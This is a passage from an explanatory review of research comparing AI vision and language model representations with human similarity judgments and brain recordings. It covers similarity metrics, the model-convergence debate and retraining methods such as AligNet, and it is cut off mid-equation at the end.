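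Models trained on images together with text were more human-like overall than conventional networks. They lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or made it the only available cue. An average over all conditions would not have shown this, because the models resembled people only where local details were informative.

In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between 50 people and 1,038 networks. Participants had to recognise objects such as bananas and shovels from highly fragmented pictures, which requires joining the pieces into a contour. Most of the networks did barely better than chance, although those trained on very large datasets began to approach human performance. Both experiments measured recognition rather than similarity between representations, so they don't give the networks an alignment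 score, but they show that most models in a very large sample can lack an ability that people have. When few or no models have an ability, comparing them with one another can reveal little about its effects.

### What makes language models more human-like

Similar comparisons exist for language models. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, examined 77 models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They chose 128 objects from THINGS, such as lion, banjo and car, and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third.

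They used the answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, much as researchers do with human answers. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled this space to fit the human one as closely as possible. The alignment score was the share of variation in the human positions that the fitted model positions explained.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of alignment. Neither the number of parameters nor training on images as well as text had much influence. The second strongest predictor is less clear. The abstract emphasises the size of the model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, but the main results emphasise the width of other layers and the length of text a model can process.

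Studdiford and colleagues inferred the models' representations from their answers, so the effect of instruction tuning could come from better representations, better answers or both. A model without such training may organise concepts such as lions and banjos much as people do but give erratic replies when told to respond only with the name of an item. These replies would make the reconstructed space less accurate and lower the model's score. The researchers added "Answer:" to the question to help these models, but this may not have removed the difference in how reliably the models answer. They had good reason to use answers, which put people and models through the same test and avoid the need to choose which part of each model to examine.

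Alignment was also related to language models' scores on some standard tests. The relationship was stronger for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, than for MuSR, which presents puzzles as long stories. No test fully accounted for alignment, so, as in vision, a high score on a capability test does not reliably show that a model is aligned.

### Why correlations leave the cause open

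The correlation across the 491 vision models is consistent with alignment helping models learn, but it has several other possible explanations. One is that certain training methods improve both alignment and learning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found this pattern for knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to copy another model's outputs, and for training on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 categories, before the standard one. The extra categories probably include many of the things in CIFAR-100, which would make the few-shot test easier whether or not the model's similarities resembled people's.

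Correcting for ImageNet accuracy removes only part of this problem, because two models can be equally accurate on ImageNet even if one has seen far more kinds of objects. The correction could also remove some of the benefit that the study was meant to detect, if human-like representations improve both ImageNet accuracy and few-shot learning.

The 491 models are also not independent of one another. The list contains dozens of versions of EfficientNet, a popular family of networks, and related models often share an architecture, training data and a training procedure. Almost all MobileNets, which are designed to run on phones, had low to medium alignment and learned poorly from few examples. Statistical tests that treat each version as separate evidence will make the relationship look more certain than it is.

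Comparisons within a model family avoid some of these differences, and their results are mixed. Making ResNets deeper raised their alignment but not their few-shot performance. Deeper models in the related ResNet-RS family were better at few-shot learning but no more aligned. Larger Swin Transformers improved on both. If alignment were the main cause of few-shot performance, the deeper ResNets should have improved at few-shot learning too.

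Causation could also run the other way, with pressure to learn quickly making representations more human-like. Demircan and colleagues tested this with four existing image models, which they kept fixed. They trained another network on thousands of short tasks, such as working out from a few pictures and feedback that the relevant category was "small animals" or "fabric items". The network learned to do this by transforming the image models' representations. It never saw human similarity judgments, but for all four models the transformed representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the originals did.

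A control condition separated the effect of learning quickly from the effect of seeing meaningful categories. A second network received the same tasks and correct answers, but could learn a fixed response to each task, so it never had to infer a new one from examples. Its representations matched human behaviour less well in most comparisons, and matched high-level visual areas of the brain less well for all four image models.

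Human concepts still entered the experiment indirectly, because the tasks were derived from CLIP, which had learned from captions that people wrote. But both networks had this same source of concepts, so it can't explain the difference between them. Training a model to learn from few examples can therefore raise its alignment. This alone could produce a correlation like the one across the 491 models, even if alignment didn't help a model learn.

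## Whether similarity scores show shared processing

A model can get a high alignment score while relying on features quite different from those people use, and its score can depend as much on the test images as on the model itself. Yet researchers who compare models usually assume that a high score means a model processes pictures much as people do.

### How different systems get the same score

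Suppose people compared objects only by outline and a model compared them only by surface texture. Both are given pictures of two cats and two cars. The cats are furry and the cars are metal, so sorting by outline or by texture gives the same two groups. If similar pictures have a distance of 1 and dissimilar ones a distance of 10, the two tables of distances are identical, and their correlation is 1.

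Now replace one cat with a metal statue of a cat, and one car with a car covered in fur.

| Pair | People (outline) | Model (texture) |
|---|---|---|
| furry cat–metal cat | 1 | 10 |
| furry car–metal car | 1 | 10 |
| furry cat–furry car | 10 | 1 |
| metal cat–metal car | 10 | 1 |
| furry cat–metal car | 10 | 10 |
| metal cat–furry car | 10 | 10 |

The correlation falls to −0.5, although neither the people nor the model changed. Ordinary photographs rarely separate outline from texture, so the New York University researchers had to make silhouettes and patches of fur to find the difference.

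In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems that transform their inputs by very different mathematical functions. When the inputs stood for birds and bicycles, the systems' similarity tables were highly correlated, a misleading match that the researchers call a "mimic effect". When the inputs stood for dogs and aeroplanes, the correlation was low. They call this dependence on the test images a "modulation effect". They argue that such misleading matches are likely in practice, because the image collections that researchers normally use have a hierarchy of categories that many different features can reproduce.

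A second problem is that some features take up more of a representation than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits had an odd sum. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new strings, but the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in their representations. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

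This can badly distort a similarity score. Suppose four inputs cover every combination of the two properties, and the easy property carries nine times as much variance as the hard one. If we correlate tables of squared distances, a network that computes only the easy property scores 0.99 against the network that computes both. A network that computes only the hard property scores −0.41, even though it also computes one of the two properties.

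The third problem comes from fitting. Researchers often let a model's features be reweighted and mixed before they compare it with people, since a model might contain the right information in the wrong proportions. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this procedure can still identify the right model:

1. They fitted 20 vision models to the human odd-one-out judgments from THINGS.
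2. They used one fitted model to generate artificial judgments, with as much disagreement as there is between people.
3. They fitted all 20 models to these judgments from scratch and checked whether the model that had generated them predicted new ones best.

With 100,000 judgments, the procedure picked the right model less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, still less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The mistakes were systematic, with one version of CLIP often winning when another model had generated the data. Restricting the fitting made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's judgments. The model that ranks first after flexible fitting may therefore not be the most human-like, particularly if several models are close to the noise ceiling.

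Even a measure with no fitting can miss differences in how networks work. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and changed how the units inside some of them were organised. They then compared the networks using representational similarity analysis and *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which both compare tables of pairwise similarities, and a Procrustes measure, which rotates one set of points to fit another. None of the scores changed significantly, but the networks differed in which parts of the image they relied on and in how well they performed on unfamiliar data.

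### Predicting the model from the brain

In most comparisons with brain recordings, researchers fit a regression that predicts each neuron's response from the model's units, then test it on new images. Suppose a model has 1,000 units, of which 100 respond exactly as the neurons do and 900 track something else. The regression can give those 900 zero weight, so the model predicts the neurons perfectly. If researchers instead try to predict the model's units from the neurons, they will fail for most of the units.

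Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada ran this second test in *Reverse predictivity for bidirectional comparison of neural networks and biological brains* (2026). According to SciTechDaily, they used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other altered versions. The models predicted the responses of neurons in the primate visual system fairly well, but those responses predicted many of the models' features poorly.

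Muzellec and Kar did not find the same imbalance when they compared neurons from one animal with neurons from another. Electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons, which may be too few to predict thousands of model units, but the sample was large enough to predict another animal's neurons. This makes it more likely that the models have features that the brain lacks.

The features that match also seem to matter more for behaviour. In a related conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) report that the best-matched model units were better than the worst-matched units at predicting how well humans and macaques told objects apart. The difference was statistically significant and held across object categories. This is useful evidence that alignment may have consequences, because it links a match with the brain to behaviour, which the similarity score does not measure.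 But the link is a correlation, and well-matched units may also differ from the others in how much they vary or how reliably they respond.

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to reduce the imbalance. They trained an image network with an added penalty that concentrated its variation in fewer dimensions, then compared it with recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex. The recordings explained 12% of the variance in an ordinary version of the network and up to 29% in the altered one. A combined score for both directions rose from about 20% to 31%.

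Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in the usual direction, the network's ability to predict neurons, as modest. However, because the combined score is a harmonic mean, the published figures imply that this ability fell from perhaps 60% (rounding makes this figure imprecise) to about 33%. A network with fewer effective dimensions may also be easier to predict from any source, so the higher reverse score does not necessarily mean that its features became more like the brain's.

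Comparing real brains with one another provides a standard for addressing both one-way testing and overly flexible mappings. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses from another's, then using it in both directions between model and brain. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should pass only if it is as similar to brains as brains are to one another.

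### Do capable models converge on one representation?

If all sufficiently capable models represented the world in the same way as brains, nobody would need to make models more human-like on purpose. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) proposes a similar idea. It argues that networks with different training data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's view that visible things are shadows of a deeper reality. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

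Their evidence included comparisons between vision models and language models. For each captioned image, they measured how much the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model overlapped with the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that some similarity scores rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the CKA that unrelated representations get by chance. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely. To estimate the effect of chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, recalculated the scores and used the results as a new zero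 point.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on neighbour overlap because, with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, unrelated models share only about 1% of them. The researchers conclude that models converge on which things are close together, but not on the overall arrangement or on exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

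Later work disputes where to draw that line:

- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, connected all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of links. More capable models increasingly shared the same links, which You and colleagues take as global convergence. The lengths of the links converged much less.
- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of those shared links simply join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure is mostly local after all. They also argue that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend, because the chance level of the best-matching layers can itself grow with model size. For one family of language models the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, but the upward trend survived when they compared fixed layers.
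- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tests neighbour overlap on much larger image collections. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, the overlap collapses unless the number of neighbours grows with the collection, which suggests that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the test also became harder: the ten closest pictures out of a million are far more alike than the ten closest out of a thousand.

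The evidence for shared neighbours is fairly good at the scale of about a thousand items, but it is still unclear whether the whole arrangement converges. All of these studies compare models with one another, so even if they are right about convergence, the models could be converging on something unlike human representations.

In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault treats convergence between networks and the brain as the default but lists four gaps. One, the "predictive gap", is that networks explain only about half of the variance in high-level visual neurons, much as they did ten years ago. He cites one study in which networks above about 70% accuracy on ImageNet matched both neurons and human judgments less well, and another in which more data kept improving the match with behaviour but not with neurons. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*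 (2026) points out that an average score can also hide differences. For example, two models that each explain half of the variance may explain different halves.

Mineault's "geometry gap" is the imbalance that Muzellec and Kar found. Networks seem to have many dimensions that the brain lacks, and he suggests that some of these are brittle features that don't generalise. He notes in support that networks trained to resist adversarial examples are easier to predict from the brain's neurons. Other researchers have found a small set of dimensions that brains and many networks share. Mineault sees no contradiction, because their method emphasises high-variance dimensions and can largely miss the many low-variance ones unique to each network.

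### Choosing the measure, the models and the images

Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of similarity measure can change which models appear most brain-like. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports that stricter measures are better than flexible ones at separating families of models, although this test assumes that models in the same family are more alike.

Agreeing on a measure would not settle whether similarity scores show shared processing. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that representational similarity analysis, CKA and a Procrustes measure ranked 27 representations similarly, but that the order changed with choices made within a measure, such as how to calculate distance. Using few categories also makes scores coarse. Five categories have only ten pairs, so a rank correlation without ties can change only in steps of about 0.012, and four of the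 models got exactly the same score.

In the Re-Align (2026) challenge, teams competed on these choices. In one track, they tried to find the 20 models, out of 141, with the highest average CKA. In the other, they tried to find 1,000 images on which the models' representations differed most. The challenge received seven submissions, and the same team won both tracks.

For the first track, a computer search described in Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* picked small convolutional networks, many of them designed for phones, as the models that best matched one another. The team had expected vision transformers. The chosen networks had an average CKA of 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the baseline. The team suggests that small networks have too little capacity to develop representations of their own, but did not test this by varying capacity alone. If the team is right,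 high agreement between models can be a sign of limited ability, which fits poorly with the idea that models converge as they become more capable.

For the second track, the team chose only pictures of dogs and wild relatives such as wolves. Images of dogs, cars and furniture differ mainly by category, which any competent classifier can separate, so models agree on them easily. With only dogs and their relatives, most of this agreement disappears, and the rest depends on pose, breed, background and texture. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* reports that average CKA on these images was 0.446, while the entry in 72nd place reached only 0.607.

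*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), by the winners of the challenge, concludes that CKA on mixed images mainly measures whether models can do the same task. The challenge did not involve human data, but the same problem affects comparisons with people. For example, networks trained on only a few broad categories score high on THINGS.

### Interpreting high scores and null results

A high score shows that a model and people agree on the distinctions that dominate a set of items. To argue that they also process those items in the same way, researchers need to test pictures for which other explanations make different predictions. Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte recommend choosing or designing images on which competing models' predictions differ, as described in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince,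 Wang and colleagues (2025) used specially altered images to find differences that high scores on natural photographs can hide.

Measurement error can also hide an effect of alignment on something else, such as few-shot learning. Suppose the kind of similarity that helps learning correlates at 0.5 with how fast models learn, but an alignment score correlates at only 0.4 with that kind of similarity. If the score's errors are unrelated to learning, the score will correlate with learning at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A small study could easily miss a correlation this weak. A null result is more informative if the score can detect known differences between models and if several reasonable measures give the same answer.

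Measurement error can also create a correlation. If a score mostly reflects whether a model separates dogs from cars, it will predict performance on other tasks that require separating broad categories, even if capturing finer human-like similarities doesn't help. So measurement error is not a reason to assume the true effect is larger than the observed one.

When retraining raises a model's alignment score, it may have changed only the features that the score emphasises. A model can also change in ways that affect its behaviour while its score stays the same, as the digit-recognition networks did. In both cases, researchers also have to test the retrained model on tasks used in neither the training nor the score.

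## Experiments that retrain models on human similarity judgments

Researchers can get better evidence of what alignment causes by testing a model before and after raising its alignment. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They used a method called AligNet to retrain a range of vision models on simulated human judgments, and most of the models became better at learning from few examples and at recognising unusual images. But AligNet also trains each model to copy a stronger one, which could improve it even without human judgments.

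### Matching people without losing detail

The way to raise alignment with the least compute is to keep a model's weights fixed and learn a linear transformation of its representations. The transformation stretches and mixes the numbers in each representation until the similarities between representations match people's judgments. But THINGS judgments mostly test distinctions between broad groups, so a transformation can fit them well while making the representations of all dogs nearly identical, which makes it hard for a classifier to tell breeds apart.

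*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) introduced a transformation called gLocal to avoid this. It is trained to fit the human judgments, with a penalty for changing which images are each other's nearest neighbours. A version without the penalty matched people slightly better but did worse on *downstream tasks*, such as classification, which researchers use to test a representation after training. Later researchers describe gLocal's benefits differently. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning with You*, credit it with substantial gains in few-shot learning and anomaly detection. Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, say that it maintains or slightly improves performance.

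Sundaram and colleagues used a different kind of judgment in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* (2024). They used NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 image triplets. Each triplet has a reference image and two computer-generated variations, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. All three images show roughly the same thing, so people had to compare pose, layout, shape and colour. According to Hu and colleagues, models retrained on these choices became better at counting objects, at segmentation (marking which parts of an image belong to which object) and at finding other pictures of the same object. The models largely kept their scores on other benchmarks.

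### How AligNet works

THINGS judgments cover only 1,854 photographs, one for each kind of object. AligNet extends them to a much larger collection by fitting one model to the judgments and using it to label new images:

1. **Fit a teacher.** Muttenthaler and colleagues took SigLIP, a large model trained on images with text, and learned a linear transformation of its representations from THINGS. For each set of three objects, they used an estimate of how often people would choose each pair as the closest. A penalty kept the transformation near the original representations, for the same reason as in gLocal. The teacher's agreement with people on held-out choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.
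2. **Cluster ImageNet.** They applied the transformation to the teacher's representations of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and sorted the photographs into clusters of similar ones.
3. **Make triplets.** They drew 10 million sets of three images, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
4. **Label the triplets.** For each set, the teacher produced three probabilities, one for each pair being the closest.
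5. **Train students.** They then *fine-tuned* other models, meaning that they trained them further, to reproduce these probabilities.

The training objective has two parts. For images *i*, *j* and *k*, let $S'_{ij}$ be the similarity between the teacher's representations of *i* and *j*, computed as a dot product. The teacher's probability that *i* and *j* are the closest pair is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S'_{ij}/\tau')}{\exp(S'_{ij}/\tau') + \exp(S'_{ik}/\tau') + \exp(S'_{jk}/\tau')}$$

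The student's probability *q* has the same form but uses the student's similarities. The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities, and Muttenthaler and colleagues set it to 1 for the teacher and 100 for the students. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{triplets}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log\frac{p}{q} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert\theta^* - \theta\rVert^2$$

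where *B* is the number of triplets in a batch, θ* stands for the student's original weights and θ for its current ones.

The first part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.18. The student lowers it by raising its first probability to 0.7 and no further. If the target were a single label for the closest pair, the loss would keep falling until the student was certain, even on triplets on which people disagree. The second part penalizes changes to the student's weights, which helps the student keep the fine distinctions it learned earlier.

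### How closely the retrained models match people

The students were all vision transformers. Some were originally trained on category labels, one on writing captions, one on matching images with text, and two (DINOv1 and DINOv2) on images alone. Retraining raised their agreement with people on THINGS from 35–51% to 59–63%, and a few students slightly outscored their teacher.

New judgments are a better test because the labels ultimately came from THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgments from 473 people in the Levels dataset, which has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

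| Triplets | Students before | Students after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

The retrained models score higher than humans on coarse and boundary triplets because the two scores are calculated differently. Five people judged each triplet. A model's score is how often it matched the majority, while the human score is how often one person matched the majority of the other four. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of picking the candelabra. A model that always picks it will match the majority of five people at least 68% of the time, but a single person will match the majority of the other four at most 60% of the time. The models are therefore good at predicting the typical answer, which no individual gives every time.

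Coarse judgments improved most, as one would expect from training on THINGS. Fine judgments improved for every student except DINOv1, which stayed at 62.9%. This gain surprised the researchers because THINGS has few fine judgments. In older sets of similarity ratings within a single category, agreement rose for animals and cars but showed no clear change for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suggest that THINGS has fewer examples of these last three categories.

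The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and between 0.4 and 0.5 afterward (the main text and the supplement give slightly different figures). The models' representations became much more similar to one another.

For comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the same triplets to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose 2025 model that handles both images and text. It matched the majority on 61.3% of coarse triplets. Every student scored lower than this before retraining and higher afterwards.

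### Effects on learning and robustness

The researchers tested one-shot learning by fitting a simple classifier to each frozen model's representations, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths had done. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. In the best case, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising breeds of cats and dogs. The paper shows the other eight results only as points on a graph.

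They tested robustness to distribution shift with the BREEDS benchmark, in which classifiers learn a broad category, such as dogs, from some breeds and are then tested on others. Every model improved on all four tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify photographs, all the models in the main comparison improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Some results got worse:

- SigLIP models lost a little accuracy on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and on ImageNet-R, with its paintings, toys and statues. The average model gained 1.8 points on the first and 1.4 on the second.
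- SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained nothing or got worse on variants of ImageNet, although it still improved in most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests.
- DINOv1 became slightly worse at judging which of two distorted image patches people would find closer to the original.

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the robustness gains as comparable to those from adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately misleading images, but this is true only on average. A standard model retrained with AligNet scored 15.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 8.8% for a published adversarially trained model of the same size. On ImageNet-R, the AligNet model scored 40.2% and the adversarially trained model 50.7%.

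### How much of the gain comes from people

SigLIP is a strong model, so students might benefit from copying it even if it had never been fitted to human judgments. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a control called UnaligNet, using the same procedure but with the original SigLIP as the teacher and no human similarity judgments.

In one-shot learning, the differences between AligNet and UnaligNet were much smaller than those between AligNet and the original models, and the researchers attribute the gains "in large part" to the teacher and the distillation method. The human data still gave AligNet a small but statistically significant advantage over UnaligNet, which it outperformed in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. The figure of 32 out of 40 is therefore a poor measure of what human judgments add.

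Human data mattered more for agreement with people. These are the scores on coarse triplets from Levels:

| Student | Original training | Before | After UnaligNet | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | category labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa | writing captions | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP-B | matching images with text | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv1 | images alone | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
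| DINOv2 | images alone | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

For ViT-B, copying the unaligned teacher produced nearly two-thirds of the total gain in alignment. UnaligNet therefore does not hold alignment constant, and some of its benefit for one-shot learning could also come from closer agreement with people. DINOv2 offers a cleaner test, because copying the unaligned teacher made it agree less with people on coarse triplets. If it still learned faster, closer agreement on broad categories could not be the reason.

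The researchers report UnaligNet's one-shot accuracy but not its scores on BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so the contribution of human data to robustness is less certain. However, SigLIP itself improved on all four BREEDS tests when they retrained it on the labels it had helped to produce. It had no stronger model to learn from, so the gain most likely came from the structure that the transformation learned from human judgments. Extra training on ImageNet photographs could also have contributed.

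A second experiment compared AligNet and UnaligNet within ImageNet's categories. The researchers picked the 200 pairs of same-category images on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the images in each pair were. All 49 gave higher ratings to the pairs that AligNet placed closer together. Across pairs, the ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with UnaligNet's. The instructions favoured AligNet because they told people to ignore superficial visual features, and UnaligNet seemed to separate images by features such as colour and style.

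Training a model directly on human judgments can also harm it. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv1 and SigLIP-B on the THINGS choices, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the original model in almost every setting. Agreement with people was also lower than with AligNet, even on THINGS. The models overfitted despite having millions of judgments to learn from. The small number of photographs, the random choice of triplets, and the use of single answers instead of probabilities may all have contributed. The number of judgments is probably not the limiting factor, since AligNet kept most of its benefit with a hundredth of its triplets.

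None of these controls shows that the useful information has to come from similarity judgments. Mehta and Bonner found that training on a few broad categories, including ones from a hierarchy of word meanings, also makes networks more human-like. Fitting AligNet's teacher model to such a hierarchy instead of to similarity judgments would show whether AligNet needs people's judgments or only a sensible set of broad categories.

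### Before or after the main training

Hu and colleagues used human judgments at the start of training instead of the end. They trained the image half of a small CLIP model on NIGHTS, then trained the whole model on 15 million captioned images. The first stage took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 3,800 for the second. A control model began the second stage with random weights.

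They tested both models on *zero-shot* classification, in which a model matches a picture to the name of a category without seeing labelled examples. The model that started with human judgments did better than the control on 23 of 29 benchmarks, tied on one and did worse on five. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 18.9%, compared with 15.1% for the control. It trailed by 3.2 points on Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects, and by 0.3 points or less on the other four, which included judging distance and recognising types of aircraft.

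The same judgments had a very different effect when used after the main training. Following Sundaram and colleagues' method, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished control model on NIGHTS. It learned to predict 91% of the human choices, but its zero-shot accuracy fell to near chance. When it had to find the right caption for a photograph, its first choice was correct 1.3% of the time, down from 14.2%. This is probably because the image half of the model changed while the text half stayed fixed, so pictures no longer matched their descriptions. Sundaram and colleagues' models may have avoided such a drop because counting and segmentation can use the image representations alone.

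The evidence that starting with human judgments helps is weaker than the count of 23 out of 29 suggests. Hu and colleagues did not include a control model trained first on the NIGHTS images without the human choices, so the gain could come from any useful early training on images. They also report only a single run per benchmark, although they note that the random starting weights alone can change ImageNet accuracy by several points. Both models were weak by current standards, and a stronger model might gain less.

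### Multimodal language models

Models that answer in words can learn a reason along with each choice. E, Du and colleagues (2026) took the reasons from the 66-dimension summary of THINGS in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*. For each human choice, they removed one dimension at a time and recalculated how likely the choice was. They treated the dimension whose removal changed the likelihood most, such as "metallic", as the reason. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and they trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model, to give the explanation followed by the choice.

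| Qwen3-VL size (parameters) | Agreement with human choices | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 53.4% → 56.8% | 48.4% → 51.6% | 83.0% → 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.3% → 57.0% | 50.7% → 54.2% | 83.91% → 83.86% |
| 30 billion | 55.4% → 56.2% | 53.2% → 57.6% | 87.4% → 83.9% |

The "before" figures for human choices come from asking the original models to reason step by step. MMMU contains questions from many academic disciplines, and MMBench is a broad test of multimodal skills. All three models improved on MMMU after alignment, by 3.1 to 4.3 points, so only the MMBench results support E and colleagues' conclusion that alignment slightly reduces performance on general tasks.

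Neither change can easily be attributed to the human judgments, because they made up only about a quarter of the training examples. The rest were general material, such as captions and questions about documents, which the researchers added to keep the models from losing other skills. Comparing the retrained models with the originals can't separate the effect of the judgments from that of the general material. A model trained on the general material alone would be a fairer baseline.

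The explanations were also less human than the method implies, because nobody asked the participants for their reasons. When E and colleagues had another AI model grade a sample, it judged 70% of the explanations logically valid and only 55% free of forced connections. Training on the explanations still worked better than naming the key dimension in the prompt, which lowered the smallest model's agreement from 53.4% to 49.0%.

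### Which judgments help with which tasks

Human similarity judgments seem to help most when a task depends on the distinctions people made. Broad judgments like those in THINGS teach a model that a lizard belongs with other animals, even if its colour and texture resemble a plant's. This helps on BREEDS, because a classifier that has seen only some breeds needs the model to represent the others close to them. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a network from random weights using only AligNet's triplets. It did about as well as the other retrained models on two of the four BREEDS tests and almost as well on THINGS. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Distinguishing 1,000 categories takes details that broad judgments don't contain, so gains on tasks such as recognising pet breeds probably come more from the teacher's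 original training.

The same reasoning explains why AligNet does little for blurred photographs. A model that misidentifies a blurred dog has usually failed to extract its shape, and training it to group dogs with other animals won't recover that shape. Nearly all the models changed very little on the distorted image patches, which is unsurprising because AligNet targets meaning and mainly alters a network's later layers.

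Judgments of pose, shape and colour help with a different set of tasks. Rajabi and colleagues tried to identify which of 200 pictures a person had seen by using an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity at the scalp. They trained a network to map each recording to an image model's representation of the picture, then chose the picture whose representation was closest to the network's output. When they replaced the image models with versions retrained on NIGHTS, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 42.5% for CLIP and from 20.6% to 41.9% for DINOv2. Versions aligned with gLocal did about as well as unaligned models.

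Rajabi and colleagues attribute the difference to showing each picture for only a tenth of a second. The recordings may therefore mostly reflect early impressions such as shape, orientation and colour, which NIGHTS captures better than THINGS. This explanation is plausible, but the alignment methods also differ, since gLocal only transforms a model's finished representations while the NIGHTS versions involve retraining the network. A fair test would apply one method to both sets of judgments. The advantage also shrank when Rajabi and colleagues decoded recordings from people not included in the training data. CLIP's average accuracy still rose from 7.9% to 11.4%, but DINO's hardly changed.

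Newer models may have less to gain from human similarity judgments, at least on the tasks researchers have tried. In the AligNet experiments, CLIP generally gained more than the stronger SigLIP, and SigLIP gained more than SigLIP2. The largest Qwen3-VL model's agreement with people rose by less than one point.

All of these methods give each image one fixed representation, but what people compare depends on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignored context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, the human answer was the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

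To capture this, Born and colleagues made the similarity between images *i* and *j* depend on a context image *c*:

$$s_{i,j|c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

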